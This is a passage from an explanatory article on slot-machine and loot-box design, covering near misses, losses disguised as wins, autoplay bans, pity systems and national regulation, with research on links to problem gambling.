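If a machine's sounds help make players mistake losses for wins, a different sound should help correct the mistake. Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour*, played a negative sound after both ordinary losses and losses disguised as wins. Players normally pause longer after a win than after a loss before spinning again. With the negative sound, their pauses after disguised losses became more like those after ordinary losses, and they gave lower estimates of how often they had won.

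Britain's milder rule, *RTS 14*, bars online casino games from using win sounds or visual effects when the payout is less than or equal to the stake. The game may still show the amount, display the winning lines for a short time and play a brief sound as the money moves to the player's balance. Games may also keep paying out small amounts on many lines, and these frequent partial refunds may be part of the appeal.

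### Near misses

Many players who get two cherries and a lemon on a slot machine feel that they almost won, although the result pays no more than three unrelated symbols and doesn't mean a win is coming. B. F. Skinner suggested in 1953 that such near misses encourage people to keep playing, and the idea has been popular ever since.

*Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry* (Clark, Lawrence and colleagues, 2009) tested the effect of near misses with a machine that had two reels of six pictures. On some plays the participant chose a picture on the left reel, and on others the computer chose. The right reel then spun. If it stopped on the chosen picture, which happened one time in six, the participant won 50p. If it stopped one place away, which happened two times in six, it counted as a near miss.

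Forty volunteers rated how they felt after each play. When they had chosen the picture themselves, they found near misses more unpleasant than other misses but had a stronger desire to keep playing after them. The effect came mainly from plays on which the picture passed the winning line and stopped just beyond it. When the computer had chosen the picture, near misses did not increase the desire to keep playing. In a second group of 15 people, brain scans showed that near misses activated some of the same areas as wins, including the ventral striatum, a region involved in processing rewards.

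Other studies confirm that near misses are arousing. The systematic review *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* found large skin responses to them in 10 of 11 studies. But ratings and skin responses don't measure whether people bet again, and Pisklak and colleagues found surprisingly few experiments that measured betting.

The best-known of these reported that near misses prolong play most when they make up about 30% of plays. After the wins stopped, people who had seen 30% near misses averaged 10.3 further plays, compared with 5.9 for those who had seen 15% and 6.7 for those who had seen 45%. The numbers varied so widely within each group that a few very persistent players could have produced the difference, and attempts to repeat the finding gave inconsistent results. Newer papers such as *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* still present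 the 30% figure as established. In another frequently cited experiment, every win in the first phase came directly after a near miss. Participants may have kept playing after near misses just because they noticed this pattern, which real machines don't have.

Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own tests. They recruited 296 students for a game in which each play cost five cents and one play in five paid 40 cents. After 300 plays, the researchers secretly replaced all wins with near misses for some students and with misses that looked less like wins for the others. Of the 178 students who kept playing after that point, those who saw extra near misses did not play significantly longer. Two similar experiments with eight pigeons each found no clear effect either.

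These failures are inconclusive because the test may have been unable to detect the effect of a near miss. In a final experiment, the researchers taught pigeons that a particular light meant food was coming. The birds clearly learned the link, but after the food stopped, even this reliable signal did not keep them pecking for longer.

Near misses clearly excite and annoy people, but nobody has shown convincingly that they prolong play. The British rule applies either way, because it treats manufactured near misses as deception. Under the Gambling Commission's *RTS 7*, a game may not mislead players about their chances, for example by replacing one losing result with another that looks closer to a win. Near misses that arise by chance remain legal. A simulated coin or die must also have the same odds as the real object.

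### Autoplay and stop buttons

Autoplay lets a player choose a number of spins and watch the machine make them. A stop button, or "slam stop", ends the reel animation early. It appears to let the player halt the reels, but the machine has already determined the result. "Turbo" and "quick spin" settings shorten the animation for every play.

A stop button also makes players feel in control. In the experiment by Clark and colleagues, participants rated their chances of winning higher when they had chosen the picture themselves, although the odds were one in six either way. A button that seems to stop the reels at the right moment probably encourages the same mistake. The Gambling Commission cited the illusion of control when it announced its ban in 2021.

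The evidence on autoplay is weaker. A Commission statement reprinted by About Manchester referred to research linking autoplay to players who lost track of their play, found it hard to stop or gambled on something else at the same time. This link can't show that autoplay caused these behaviours, because people who already gamble on several things at once have more reason to use it.

Britain banned autoplay on slots in 2021 and extended the ban to all online gambling products in 2025, according to the law firm Wiggin. Players must now start each game separately. In slots and other casino games, *RTS 14* requires them to release the button and press it again rather than hold it down. The standard also bans turbo and stop features, split screens, and other functions for playing several casino games at once. It makes exceptions for bonus rounds that take no extra stake and for buttons that reveal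 a whole scratchcard.

Some players complained to the Commission about the ban on autoplay, most often arguing that pressing the button each time made them less aware of their gambling. Others mentioned physical discomfort or pointed out that software can do the clicking. Such complaints made up only 0.17% of calls to the Commission's contact centre over 12 months, but the point about awareness has some support. In an observational study of 33 British amusement arcades, reviewed by Harris and Griffiths, regular players made up to 100 plays in ten minutes by hand and seemed to be on "automatic pilot". A feature called a nudge, which lets the player move a reel by one place, did interrupt them, so a button press seems to restore attention only if the player has something to decide.

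### The absorbed state

The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent years interviewing gamblers and machine designers in Las Vegas for her book *Addiction by Design* (2012). Many of the gamblers described a "zone" in which time, money and other people faded away. Some told her they played to stay in the zone rather than to win, and that a big win could annoy them because it interrupted the rhythm.

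Psychologists who have tried to measure this state call it "dark flow", after "flow", the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's word for total absorption in an activity. In *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play*, Dixon, Stange and colleagues (2017) asked players to rate five statements, including "I lost track of time" and "I forgot everything around me", from "not at all" to "extremely". They recruited people at an Ontario casino who played slot machines at least once a month, and analysed results from 136 of them.

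Each person made 250 spins on a game with one line and 250 on a game with 20 lines. Both games cost 20 cents a spin and returned 92.4% of stakes, so the expected loss on each was $3.80. But the single-line game paid out on only 13 spins, while the 20-line game paid out on 82, of which 49 were losses disguised as wins. About three-quarters of the players preferred the 20-line game.

Players with more symptoms of problem gambling reported more dark flow, with a correlation of 0.57 on the 20-line game and 0.49 on the single-line game. Players with more symptoms of depression also reported more dark flow on the 20-line game (0.51). Dixon's team suggests that absorption in the game gives some depressed people relief from brooding, which keeps them coming back. However, the correlations don't establish which came first. People with gambling problems may have learned to become absorbed in a machine,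 or they may have been easily absorbed before the problems began.

The same study used a sensor under the spin button to measure how hard players pressed it. Players tend to press harder when they are excited. They pressed about as hard after a loss disguised as a win as after a small win, and harder than after an ordinary loss. These players were experienced, so the confusion does not seem to disappear with practice.

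British rules address absorption only indirectly, by breaking the rhythm of play or reminding players of the outside world. Online slots and casino games must display how long a session has lasted and how much the player has won or lost. *RTS 14* prohibits games from encouraging players to continue after they have indicated that they want to stop, for instance by offering a free game to someone who has chosen to leave.

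### Fixed odds and tests before release

A machine could prolong play more directly by changing the odds, for example by letting new players win often at first or granting a prize when someone seems about to leave. The Gambling Commission's *Definition of terms* calls games "compensated" if they adjust the chance of winning in response to earlier payouts or takings. *RTS 7* bans compensated games online, but compensated fruit machines, which fall under separate standards, have long been common in British pubs.

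The guidance prohibits any automatic or manual intervention that changes the probabilities during play. A developer therefore can't raise or lower the odds because the machine has just paid a jackpot, the player is on a losing streak, or telemetry suggests that the player responds well to an early win. Bonus rounds may follow different rules, but only if a random event triggers them. To change the odds between sessions, the operator must take the game offline and then tell players that it has changed. A general warning that the rules may change at any time is not acceptable.

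An adaptive game could pass a check of its average return. Suppose a game returns 115% of stakes during the first fifth of a player's bets and 90% during the rest. Its overall return is 0.2 × 115% + 0.8 × 90% = 95%, the same as a game that returns 95% throughout, but new players would get a false idea of their chances. The standard therefore applies to the probabilities of each play as well as to the advertised average.

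The ban covers only the odds and prizes. It does not stop an operator from adapting the artwork, music or story to each player, although other rules, such as the ban on encouraging people to chase losses, still apply.

Under the Gambling Commission's *Testing strategy for compliance with remote gambling and software technical standards* (2021), an independent test house approved by the regulator checks a game's odds. It runs statistical tests on the random number generator, verifies the game's mathematics, reads the source code and plays the game. To check the return to player, it simulates a very large number of plays. Rare events such as jackpots may never come up in a simulation, so the test house triggers them artificially. The operator must send the report to the Commission before releasing the game.

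Measuring a game's return takes many plays because prizes vary so much. If the standard deviation of the payout is ten times the stake, a million plays still leave a standard error of 10/√1,000,000, or one percentage point, so a game that returns 95% could easily appear to return 94% or 96%. This is one reason to inspect the code as well as the results.

Changes that could affect fairness require another external test, but operators can release minor updates after testing them internally. While a game is live, operators must also compare its actual return with the advertised one. One method the Commission accepts is a daily calculation based on the last 30 days of play. Once a year, a test house audits the companies responsible for testing games and checks whether they have classified their updates correctly.

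Independent testing covers only fairness. Operators themselves test, "where appropriate", whether their games follow the rules on autoplay, speed and false celebrations. Outside experts therefore verify that a slot machine pays out as advertised, but nobody outside the company has to test before release whether people find it hard to stop playing.

### What happened after the rules changed

The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* (2023) used data from some of the largest online operators to compare the six months before the 2021 slot rules with the six months after.

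| Measure | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Slot sessions per month | 32.6 million | 39.2 million |
| Sessions longer than an hour | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Total spins | 35.6 billion | 36.5 billion |
| Spins with a stake above £2 | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Accounts losing more than £200 in a month | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| Accounts losing more than £1,000 in a month | 1.9% | 1.7% |

The Commission concluded that play had become less intense. The average number of spins per session, calculated by dividing total spins by total sessions, supports this, falling from about 182 to about 155. But the average overstates the improvement, because people started so many more sessions that the total number of spins still rose. The industry's revenue from slots rose too. The number of sessions lasting more than an hour increased by about 6%, although they made up a smaller share of all sessions.

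Surveys of slot players gave mixed results. The share who said they spent more than they could afford fell from 33% in September 2021 to 25% in March 2022. The share who reported a recent binge fell to 25% in December but was back at 33% by March. About 300 slot players answered each survey, and because the questions went to anyone who had played in the past year, some of the later answers may describe play before the change. The share who said they enjoyed online slots rose from 66% before the rules to 73% in March 2022, despite fears that the rules would reduce enjoyment.

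Even the clearer changes are hard to attribute to the rules. The Commission had no comparison group, and it introduced all the measures at once during the Covid-19 pandemic. Some companies had already removed the features voluntarily, which would make the effect look smaller, while others had introduced their own stake limits, which would make it look larger. The evaluation also could not show whether fewer people had a gambling problem, because the national health survey had changed its method.

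Players do not seem to have moved elsewhere in large numbers. The Commission found no sizeable rise in revenue from other gambling products, and the share of slot players who said they played on several tabs, browsers or accounts at once fell from 31% to 22%. The Commission also found no sign of players moving to illegal sites, but acknowledged that the size of that market is hard to measure.

After the 2019 stake cut, players could still switch to the slot games that many betting-shop terminals also offered. These games already had a £2 maximum stake but allowed a play every 2.5 seconds instead of every 20, and their share of machine play rose after the cut. At the maximum stake and full speed, a slot game with a 95% return has an expected loss of £144 an hour. That is far below the £486 that roulette could cost before the cut, but nearly 15 times what roulette costs at the new limit.

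Norway went further than Britain. In 2006 it banned slot machines from taking banknotes, and in July 2007 it removed the machines altogether. The state gambling company, Norsk Tipping, later introduced a smaller number of replacements, called Multix. People could play these only with a personal card, which let the company enforce a maximum loss across all its machines, initially 400 kroner a day and 2,200 kroner a month. Players also had to take a break after an hour of continuous play.

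The Norwegian researcher Ingeborg Lund surveyed gamblers before and after the removal. She found that they gambled less often and had fewer gambling problems afterwards, with no sign that they had switched to other games enough to offset the change. This is the strongest evidence that taking away a product can reduce harm without simply moving it elsewhere, but it is little help in judging the loss limits that came later. Those limits also could not cover foreign gambling websites, which people could still use.

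Australia has concentrated on limits that players set for themselves before they start. In trials in Queensland and South Australia, people who set a limit on a card tended to spend less, but they had volunteered and may have been ready to cut down anyway. In December 2015, Victoria introduced YourPlay, a system that lets players set time and money limits on any gaming machine in the state. Its use was voluntary, and a 2019 evaluation for the state government found that very few people had taken it up.

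In one study in the review *Behavioural Tracking and Profiling Studies Involving Objective Data Derived from Online Operators*, online casino, lottery and poker players also spent less after setting a limit. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* found possible benefits but low uptake in 11 studies of voluntary limits. People who struggle to control their gambling may be the least likely to set a limit or to keep it low. Crown Melbourne, the state's only casino, has therefore required its machine players to use a card and set a limit since December 2023.

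## How loot boxes work and what links them to harm

A slot machine takes money and pays out money, so its expected cost per hour is easy to calculate. Loot boxes usually contain virtual costumes, characters or weapons rather than money. A player who wants one particular item can't know how many boxes it will take, and the price of a single box gives little idea of what the item is likely to cost.

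### From money to prize

Players usually buy a virtual currency and spend it on draws. Suppose 1,000 gems cost $20 and a draw costs 150 gems. Each draw then costs $3, but players have to work this out for themselves. The 1,000 gems buy six draws and leave 100 gems, too few for a seventh. Brazil's 2025 ban on loot boxes for minors applies even when players pay with in-game currency bought with real money, as Spritzer, Fortim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Banning loot boxes for minors*.

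The best prizes have the lowest odds. Larche, Chini and colleagues (2019), in *Rare Loot Box Rewards Trigger Larger Arousal and Reward Responses*, describe the loot boxes in the team shooter *Overwatch*. Each box held four items, which could be common, rare, epic or legendary. The box shook for about two seconds, then threw out four coins whose colours showed how rare each item was. The items appeared three seconds later. Every box, even the worst, held at least one item labelled "rare".

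Some games let players resell what they win. Garea, Drummond and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of the Relationship between Problem Gambling, Excessive Gaming and Loot Box Purchasing*, report that more than 90% of people who sell such items on digital marketplaces get back less than the box cost. Financially, most of these prizes resemble a slot machine's "losses disguised as wins", which are payouts smaller than the bet but presented as wins.

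### What a 0.6% chance costs

If a character has a 0.6% chance of appearing in each draw and a draw costs $3, a player needs an average of about 167 draws (1/0.006) to get it, which cost about $500. About one player in ten would still not have the character after 380 draws and $1,140.

Some games therefore guarantee the item after a certain number of failures. Players often call this rule "pity". It is common in gacha games, which take their name from Japanese capsule-toy machines. If the 90th draw always succeeds, the average number of draws is

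1 + 0.994 + 0.994² + … + 0.994⁸⁹ = (1 − 0.994⁹⁰) / 0.006 ≈ 69.7

Each term is the probability that the player still needs to make that draw. The average cost is about $209 and the maximum is $270. The average is misleading because about 59% of players who keep going until they get the character will fail the first 89 draws (0.994⁸⁹) and pay the full $270.

A guarantee may also cover only the top class of prize, not the advertised character. In one common version, the first top prize has a 50% chance of being the advertised character, and if it isn't, the next one will be.

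| Rule | Average draws | Average cost | Highest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | 167 | $500 | No limit |
| Character guaranteed at the 90th draw | 70 | $209 | $270 |
| Top prize guaranteed at the 90th draw, with a 50% chance of the right character the first time | 105 | $314 | $540 |

The guarantee also changes the reward schedule. It limits players' losses but gives them a reason to keep going after a run of failures. Players who then feel that they are due a win are right, unlike slot machine players who feel the same. After 60 failures, the average number of draws still needed has fallen from 70 to about 28, or $83. Someone who would never have paid $209 for the character might sensibly pay $83, especially if the count resets to zero when the character leaves the shop.

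### How players react to rare prizes

Larche's team tested whether players respond to rare items as gamblers respond to big wins. In their first experiment, 47 students who had recently played *Overwatch* watched videos of 49 real loot boxes being opened. After each video, they rated how excited they felt and how much they wanted to open another box, and stated how many game credits they would pay for the contents.

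| Best item in the box | Number of boxes | Credits players would pay | Excitement (1 to 5) | Urge to open another (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 29 | 189 | 1.5 | 25 |
| Epic | 15 | 347 | 2.2 | 33 |
| Legendary | 5 | 987 | 3.4 | 44 |

The students reported the strongest urge to open another box after seeing the best prizes. Slot machine players also report a stronger urge to continue after a win than after a loss. However, the students were watching someone else's boxes and had no money at stake. The rarest items were also the most valuable, so the experiment can't separate the effect of rarity from that of value. As with near misses on slot machines, a reported urge to continue may not lead to another purchase.

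The way a loot box reveals its contents may add to the excitement. In *It's the Attraction of Winning That Draws You in*, a study of British gamers' reasons for buying loot boxes, many players described drawn-out openings with sound, light and vibration. One described a football game that seemed about to reveal Ronaldo and then showed a much lesser player. This resembles the manufactured near misses that British rules prohibit in online gambling.

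### The correlation with problem gambling

*Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling* (Zendle and Cairns, 2018) surveyed 7,422 adult gamers recruited on Reddit. People without gambling problems typically spent $1 to $10 a month on loot boxes, while the 104 problem gamblers typically spent $20 to $40. The severity of people's gambling problems accounted for about 5% of the variation in loot box spending, but only 0.4% of the variation in spending on other in-game items. It therefore seems unlikely that problem gamblers just spend more on everything.

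The recruitment message told people that the survey was about loot boxes and gambling, which may have attracted those who had trouble with both. To address this, Zendle and Cairns (2019), in *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling*, surveyed another 1,172 gamers who did not know the survey's aim. The result was almost the same, again about 5%. The link may be stronger among older teenagers, for whom *Adolescents and loot boxes* puts the figure at 12%.

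Garea and colleagues combined 15 studies with 16,229 participants and found an average correlation of 0.26 between loot box spending and gambling problems, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.38. *Loot boxes, problem gambling and problem video gaming* (2021), another review of much the same literature, found a correlation of 0.27 and a positive link in 12 of 13 publications. But the results in Garea's analysis varied far more than chance would explain, and two samples made up almost entirely of university students showed negative correlations.

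A correlation of 0.26 means that loot box spending and gambling problems share about 7% of their variation. Sceptics can fairly call this small, and loot box spending would be a poor way to identify problem gamblers. But Zendle and Cairns cite a similar correlation, 0.25, between problem gambling and alcohol dependence, a link that clinicians take seriously.

The games industry also disputes the comparison with gambling. The ESRB, which issues age ratings for games in North America, has likened loot boxes to baseball cards because "you always get something". Other industry representatives have compared them to Kinder Surprise eggs. Garea and colleagues reply that spending on collectable card games, whose cards also come in sealed packs, shows no link with problem gambling. If surprise alone explained the link between loot box spending and problem gambling, spending on card packs should be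 linked to it too.

Not every recent study finds the link. *Internet Gaming Disorder, Problem Gambling Symptoms and Mental Health in Spanish Adolescents*, a 2026 survey, found that teenagers who made in-game purchases of any kind had gambling scores about 74% higher after adjustment for other factors. Opening loot boxes made no significant difference to the scores. But the survey recorded only whether teenagers had opened loot boxes, so its data don't distinguish someone who opened one from someone who opened hundreds.

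Another problem is that a player who thinks of loot boxes as gambling may count them when a questionnaire asks about gambling. This would produce some correlation even if the player did no conventional gambling.

### Which comes first

Loot boxes may lead people into gambling, or they may attract people who already gamble. A trait such as impulsivity could also make the same people more likely to both gamble and buy loot boxes. Researchers can rule out some of these explanations, depending on how they collect their evidence.

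| Type of study | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One survey that also asks about other purchases | Problem gamblers spend more on everything | Which behaviour came first, and whether a trait explains both |
| Repeated surveys of people who don't yet gamble | Current gambling led to the loot box purchases | Whether a trait explains both |
| Comparison before and after a game drops loot boxes | Loot boxes make no difference to what problem gamblers spend, if nothing else changed | Whether loot boxes cause gambling problems |
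| Experiment that assigns people to loot boxes at random | A trait explains the difference between groups | Effects that take longer than the experiment |

Brooks and Clark (2022), in *The gamblers of the future?*, followed young adult gamers for six months, including 415 who did not gamble at the start. Those who had spent more on loot boxes were more likely to take up gambling and later spent more on it. Spending on items with known contents did not predict either outcome. There was also some evidence of a link in the opposite direction. Among people who had not used loot boxes, those with mistaken beliefs about gambling went on to spend more on loot boxes.

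Palmer, Brooks and Clark (2025) tried to repeat this study in Canada in *A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes*, but had to discard 60% of the first round of responses, many of which probably came from bots. Of the 83 remaining participants who were not gambling at the time, 54 answered the second survey, and seven of those had started gambling. With so few cases, the standard test found no significant link between loot box spending and starting to gamble, although it did find a link between loot box spending and the amount people later spent on gambling.

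Palmer and colleagues then ran a Bayesian analysis that used the first study's results as its starting point, so it isn't an independent confirmation. It gave moderate support to the link, with the odds of starting to gamble rising by 27% for each doubling of loot box spending. For someone with a 10% chance of starting, one doubling would raise it to about 12%. Of the 83 "non-gamblers", 35 had gambled before, so some of those who "started" may have been going back to it.

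*Teens who play video games with gambling-like elements* (2025), by Eva Grosemans and colleagues, is the largest recent study of this kind and surveyed Belgians aged 10 to 17 twice, a year apart. More than 2,000 people answered each survey, but only 561 answered both. Those who had used gambling-like features in games were modestly more likely to gamble a year later, while earlier gambling did not predict later use of such features. The features included prize wheels, casino-style games and gambling videos as well as loot boxes, and scratch cards were the most popular form of gambling, so the study doesn't show that loot boxes lead to serious gambling problems.

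In a comment for Science Media Centre Spain's *Adolescents who play video games with loot boxes and other gambling-like elements* (2025), the media researcher Hibai López González called the order of events an important finding. That order makes it less likely that gambling came first, but a shared trait can produce the same order. For example, impulsive children might discover loot boxes at 12 and scratch cards at 16 because games are easier for a 12-year-old to get. Loot boxes would then predict gambling even if they had no effect on it.

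Traits shared by loot box buyers and gamblers may help explain the link between the two activities. *Exploring the relationships between psychological variables and loot box engagement, part 1*, a survey of 1,495 loot box buyers and 1,223 buyers of other game content, found that risky loot box use was associated with impulsivity, mistaken beliefs about gambling and a wish for distraction. A follow-up analysis, *Exploring the relationships between psychological variables and loot box engagement, part 2* (Spicer, Close and colleagues, 2024), suggested that beliefs about gambling explain the move from games to gambling better than loot boxes alone. In *Loot boxes and problem gambling* (2022), some players described making this move themselves, most often citing a search for excitement, the feeling that gambling had become normal, and the addictive nature of both activities.

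When the developer of *Heroes of the Storm* removed loot boxes from the game, problem gamblers spent significantly less in it, according to *Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed*. This supports the idea that random prizes attract spending from people who already have gambling problems. However, in one analysis the result was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

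*Scrutinizing the Gateway Relationship Between Gaming and Gambling Disorder* (Siste, King and colleagues, 2025) found 289 publications on the overlap between gaming and gambling, of which only 12 followed people over time. All five studies of teenagers found that exposure to things such as loot boxes, virtual currencies or gambling advertisements predicted later gambling problems. Of the four studies that tested this in adults, two found an effect and two did not. One of the null results came from an experiment in which brief exposure to gambling-like rewards did not affect how much risk players took afterwards, but an experiment that short can't show what years of loot boxes might do.

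Garea and colleagues consider it more plausible that existing problems lead people to loot boxes than that loot boxes cause those problems, because the first explanation does not require loot boxes to create a disorder. The newer studies make it more likely than it seemed in 2021 that loot boxes also contribute to problems, but none has followed people for long enough, or controlled for shared traits well enough, to show that loot boxes cause gambling disorder.

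### Who spends the most

People with gambling problems may lose more than they can afford on loot boxes, whatever caused their problems. In *Secondary analysis of loot box data*, Close, Spicer and colleagues (2021) combined data on 7,771 loot box buyers from earlier surveys. The top 5% of spenders, who each paid more than $100 a month, accounted for about half of total spending. Spending rose with the severity of gambling problems but had no significant correlation with earnings, so the biggest spenders were not simply the people who earned the most.

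These figures don't mean that problem gamblers provide half of the revenue. In the 2018 survey by Zendle and Cairns, problem gamblers were 1.4% of the participants. If each had spent five times as much as the average participant, together they would have accounted for 7% of the total. Many of the biggest spenders must therefore be people without a serious gambling problem, unless the survey missed many problem gamblers. There may also be an error in the opposite direction, because *Loot box engagement*, a review of the field, warns that people with gambling problems were over-represented in some samples, including the data that Close and colleagues used. Companies' payment records would be better evidence than people's memories of what they spent.

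Whether loot box spending looks harmful can depend on whether it is measured against income. Etchells, Morgan and Quintana (2022), in *Loot box spending is associated with problem gambling but not mental wellbeing*, surveyed 2,728 players of games with loot boxes and confirmed the link with problem gambling but found none with wellbeing. *Loot box spending is associated with greater distress*, a 2025 reanalysis, found that people who spent more relative to their disposable income were also more distressed. Income matters because fifty dollars a month may be trivial for one player but a serious problem for another. The reanalysis can't show that loot boxes caused the distress, since distress could also lead people to spend more.

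Among teenagers, too, a small share of players accounts for most of the spending. *Heavy spenders in digital games* (Meschik, Hammer and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 2,308 Austrian pupils aged 10 to 19, found that 10% of players accounted for 61.4% of all in-game spending. Heavy spenders were more likely to show signs of gaming disorder and gambling disorder, although only 103 pupils had gambled and answered the questions about gambling problems. Spending had no significant link with family affluence. These figures cover all in-game purchases, so they don't show that random prizes cause the concentration. Players can no longer buy loot boxes in *Brawl Stars* or *Overwatch 2*, but both games still have other designs that encourage spending.

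## National loot box rules and what they achieved

Governments began regulating loot boxes without knowing whether loot boxes cause gambling problems, and their approaches varied widely. Belgium and the Netherlands applied gambling law. China and South Korea made companies publish the odds, while Britain let the industry write its own rules. Australia and PEGI, the body that rates games in most of Europe, raised age ratings, and Brazil banned loot boxes for minors. Researchers have often checked whether companies obey such rules, but rarely whether players then spend less or suffer less harm.

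The legal researcher Leon Xiao, who wrote the doctoral thesis *Lex Loot Boxes* (2024), did much of this checking. In several of his studies, he played the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in a country and recorded whether they sold random items and what information they gave players about the odds. These samples leave out console and PC games.

### Gambling law in Belgium and the Netherlands

Belgian law defines a game of chance broadly, as any game with a stake, something to win or lose, and an element of chance, even if chance isn't the main factor. The prize doesn't have to be money. In April 2018 the Belgian Gaming Commission concluded that paid loot boxes in *Overwatch*, *FIFA 18* and *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive* met this definition. No publisher held a gambling licence for them, so the decision amounted to a ban. The penalties were fines of up to €800,000 and up to five years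 in prison, and courts could double them if minors were involved.

Several large publishers complied without waiting for a court case. Blizzard removed paid loot boxes from *Overwatch* in Belgium in 2018, and Electronic Arts stopped selling the currency for *FIFA* player packs there in January 2019. Nintendo withdrew two mobile games from the country.

Xiao reported in *Breaking Ban* (2023) that, four years after the decision, 82 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium still made money from random items. A year earlier, a count in Britain, which had no ban, had found them in 77 of the top 100. Because the counts cover different years and charts, they don't show that the ban made loot boxes more common, but they give no sign that it made them scarce on phones. Xiao also showed that players could get around the technical blocks some companies had installed.

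He concluded that the Belgian authorities had not enforced the ban. An unenforced ban may be worse than no ban, because parents assume their children are protected and companies that obey lose business to those that don't.

The Netherlands tried to apply its gambling law to loot boxes, but the attempt failed in court. The law covers games that offer prizes where chance, rather than the player's skill, mainly decides who wins. In 2019 the Dutch gambling regulator ordered Electronic Arts to change the player packs in *FIFA*, which contain random footballers for the Ultimate Team mode, or pay penalties of up to €10 million. A lower court upheld the order, but the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, annulled it on 9 March 2022.

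The case depended on whether opening a pack is a game in its own right. The regulator treated it as a separate game, decided almost entirely by chance. The Council of State reasoned that most players open packs to build a team and play matches with it, so the packs were part of a larger game in which skill matters more than luck. Under this reasoning, a publisher is legally safer if it builds random purchases into the game than if it sells them separately, even if the odds and prices are identical.

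In British law, the test is instead whether the prize is money or worth money. The government concluded in 2022 that loot boxes do not meet the definition in the Gambling Act 2005, a position restated in *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections* (2026) by DCMS, the department responsible for the games industry. The same pack of footballers was therefore illegal gambling to the Belgian regulator but lawful in the Netherlands and Britain.

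### Published odds in China and South Korea

China has required companies to publish the odds of random items since May 2017, in the game or on its website. *Gaming the System* (Xiao, Henderson and colleagues, 2021) checked the top 100 iPhone games there. Of the 91 with loot boxes, 87 published odds somewhere, but only five did so prominently and consistently. In the others, players might have to search through menus or visit a website to find them.

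In December 2017, Apple began requiring games in its App Store to disclose loot box odds. *What are the odds?*, by Xiao and colleagues, compared compliance with this company rule in Britain and with China's disclosure law. In 2021, 64% of the British games with loot boxes published odds, compared with about 96% in China. Only one of the 75 games the researchers could assess showed the odds automatically on the purchase page.

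A law gets more companies to publish odds, but its effect on spending seems modest. Xiao, Fraser and Newall (2022), in *Opening Pandora's Loot Box*, surveyed Chinese players. About 85% of loot box buyers had seen published odds, and 19% of those, or about one in six of all buyers surveyed, said they had spent less as a result. This figure is uncertain because people can misjudge why they spent what they did.

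One reason may be that odds are hard to turn into a price. Few players who see "0.6%" will work out what a character is likely to cost. Odds for a whole class of prizes are even less informative. If a game lists a 1% chance of a "legendary" item and 20 such items are equally likely, the chance of getting a particular one is 0.05%, or one in 2,000 draws. A rule could instead require companies to disclose the average cost of getting a specific item, which they can calculate as easily as the odds.

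Published odds also have to be accurate. In January 2024 South Korea's Fair Trade Commission fined the publisher Nexon 11.6 billion won, about $9 million, over the role-playing game *MapleStory*. Players paid for "cubes" that gave their equipment random bonuses. The Commission found that Nexon had lowered the chance of popular bonuses without telling players, and that from 2011 to 2021 some of the most valuable combinations could not appear at all.

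No player could have discovered this from a few hundred attempts, because a run of failures looks the same at odds of zero and at odds of one in 100,000. British online slots go through independent tests before release to catch this kind of problem, but loot boxes usually don't.

South Korea's disclosure law took effect in March 2024. Companies must publish the odds in the game, on its website and in advertisements, which must also state that the game sells random items. A public body monitors games and can demand corrections. A company that ignores a correction order risks a fine of 20 million won or a prison sentence of up to two years for those responsible. In *Better than industry self-regulation*, Xiao and Solip Park checked leading iPhone games soon after the law took effect and found better compliance than studies had found under voluntary rules in the West. The active monitoring probably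 helped, since Belgium had heavier penalties but much lower compliance.

### Japan's ban on complete gacha

Japan acted against a single loot box design, "complete gacha", in which players had to collect a full set of random items to win the grand prize. In May 2012 the Consumer Affairs Agency announced that this design broke an old rule against card-matching promotions, which the government had written for sweets and toys sold with collectable cards. The big mobile game companies dropped the design within weeks.

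The arithmetic shows why the design was so expensive. Suppose a set has six cards, all equally likely. The first draw always yields a new card, the second does so five times in six, and so on, until only one draw in six yields the missing card. The average number of draws for the full set is

6/6 + 6/5 + 6/4 + 6/3 + 6/2 + 6/1 = 14.7

The last card alone takes six draws on average, 41% of the total. By then the player has five cards that will be nearly worthless without the sixth. If a designer makes one card so rare that it appears in only 1% of draws, completing the set takes at least 100 draws on average.

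Ordinary gacha remained legal in Japan and kept earning large sums. The ban removed one way to make players pay to finish a nearly complete collection, and it was easy to enforce because anyone could see whether a game had the feature. But it also gave companies a strong incentive to find similarly compelling designs that did not involve completing a set.

### Industry self-regulation in Britain

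After deciding that loot boxes were not gambling, the British government asked the industry to protect players itself. *Government response to the call for evidence on loot boxes* (2022) announced a working group for this purpose, and on 18 July 2023 the trade body Ukie published 11 principles. Companies agreed to stop under-18s from buying loot boxes without a parent's consent or knowledge, publish clear odds, and be lenient with refunds when a child had bought them without permission. They also promised to tell players that a game contained loot boxes before they bought or downloaded it.

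The UK government gave two reasons for not legislating: a law might have unintended consequences, and voluntary rules could adapt faster as games changed. Its *Loot boxes in video games*, published the same day as the principles, asked for more than the principles promised. It called for default spending limits of £0 on children's accounts. On the use of players' data to set loot box odds, it asked only that companies explain the practice to players. British rules for online gambling are stricter and forbid operators to change the odds because of how someone plays.

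Companies had 12 months to apply the principles. Xiao and Mie Lund then checked leading iPhone games in *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation on the Apple App Store* (2025). They found poor compliance with all the principles they tested and no real improvement after the deadline. Ukie had no power to fine companies that didn't comply, and many of the games came from foreign publishers that had never joined the working group.

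The government's own evaluation appeared on 4 December 2026. The consultancy PUBLIC ran it with the University of York between September 2024 and April 2025. It surveyed 2,331 parents and, through schools, 2,493 children aged 11 to 17. Researchers also played 20 popular mobile and PC games for two hours each and found paid loot boxes in 13. Indie Tooling's *UK tells games industry to tighten loot box protections for kids* (2026) lists the results for the eight mobile games among them:

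| What the researchers looked for | Mobile games, out of 8 |
|---|---|
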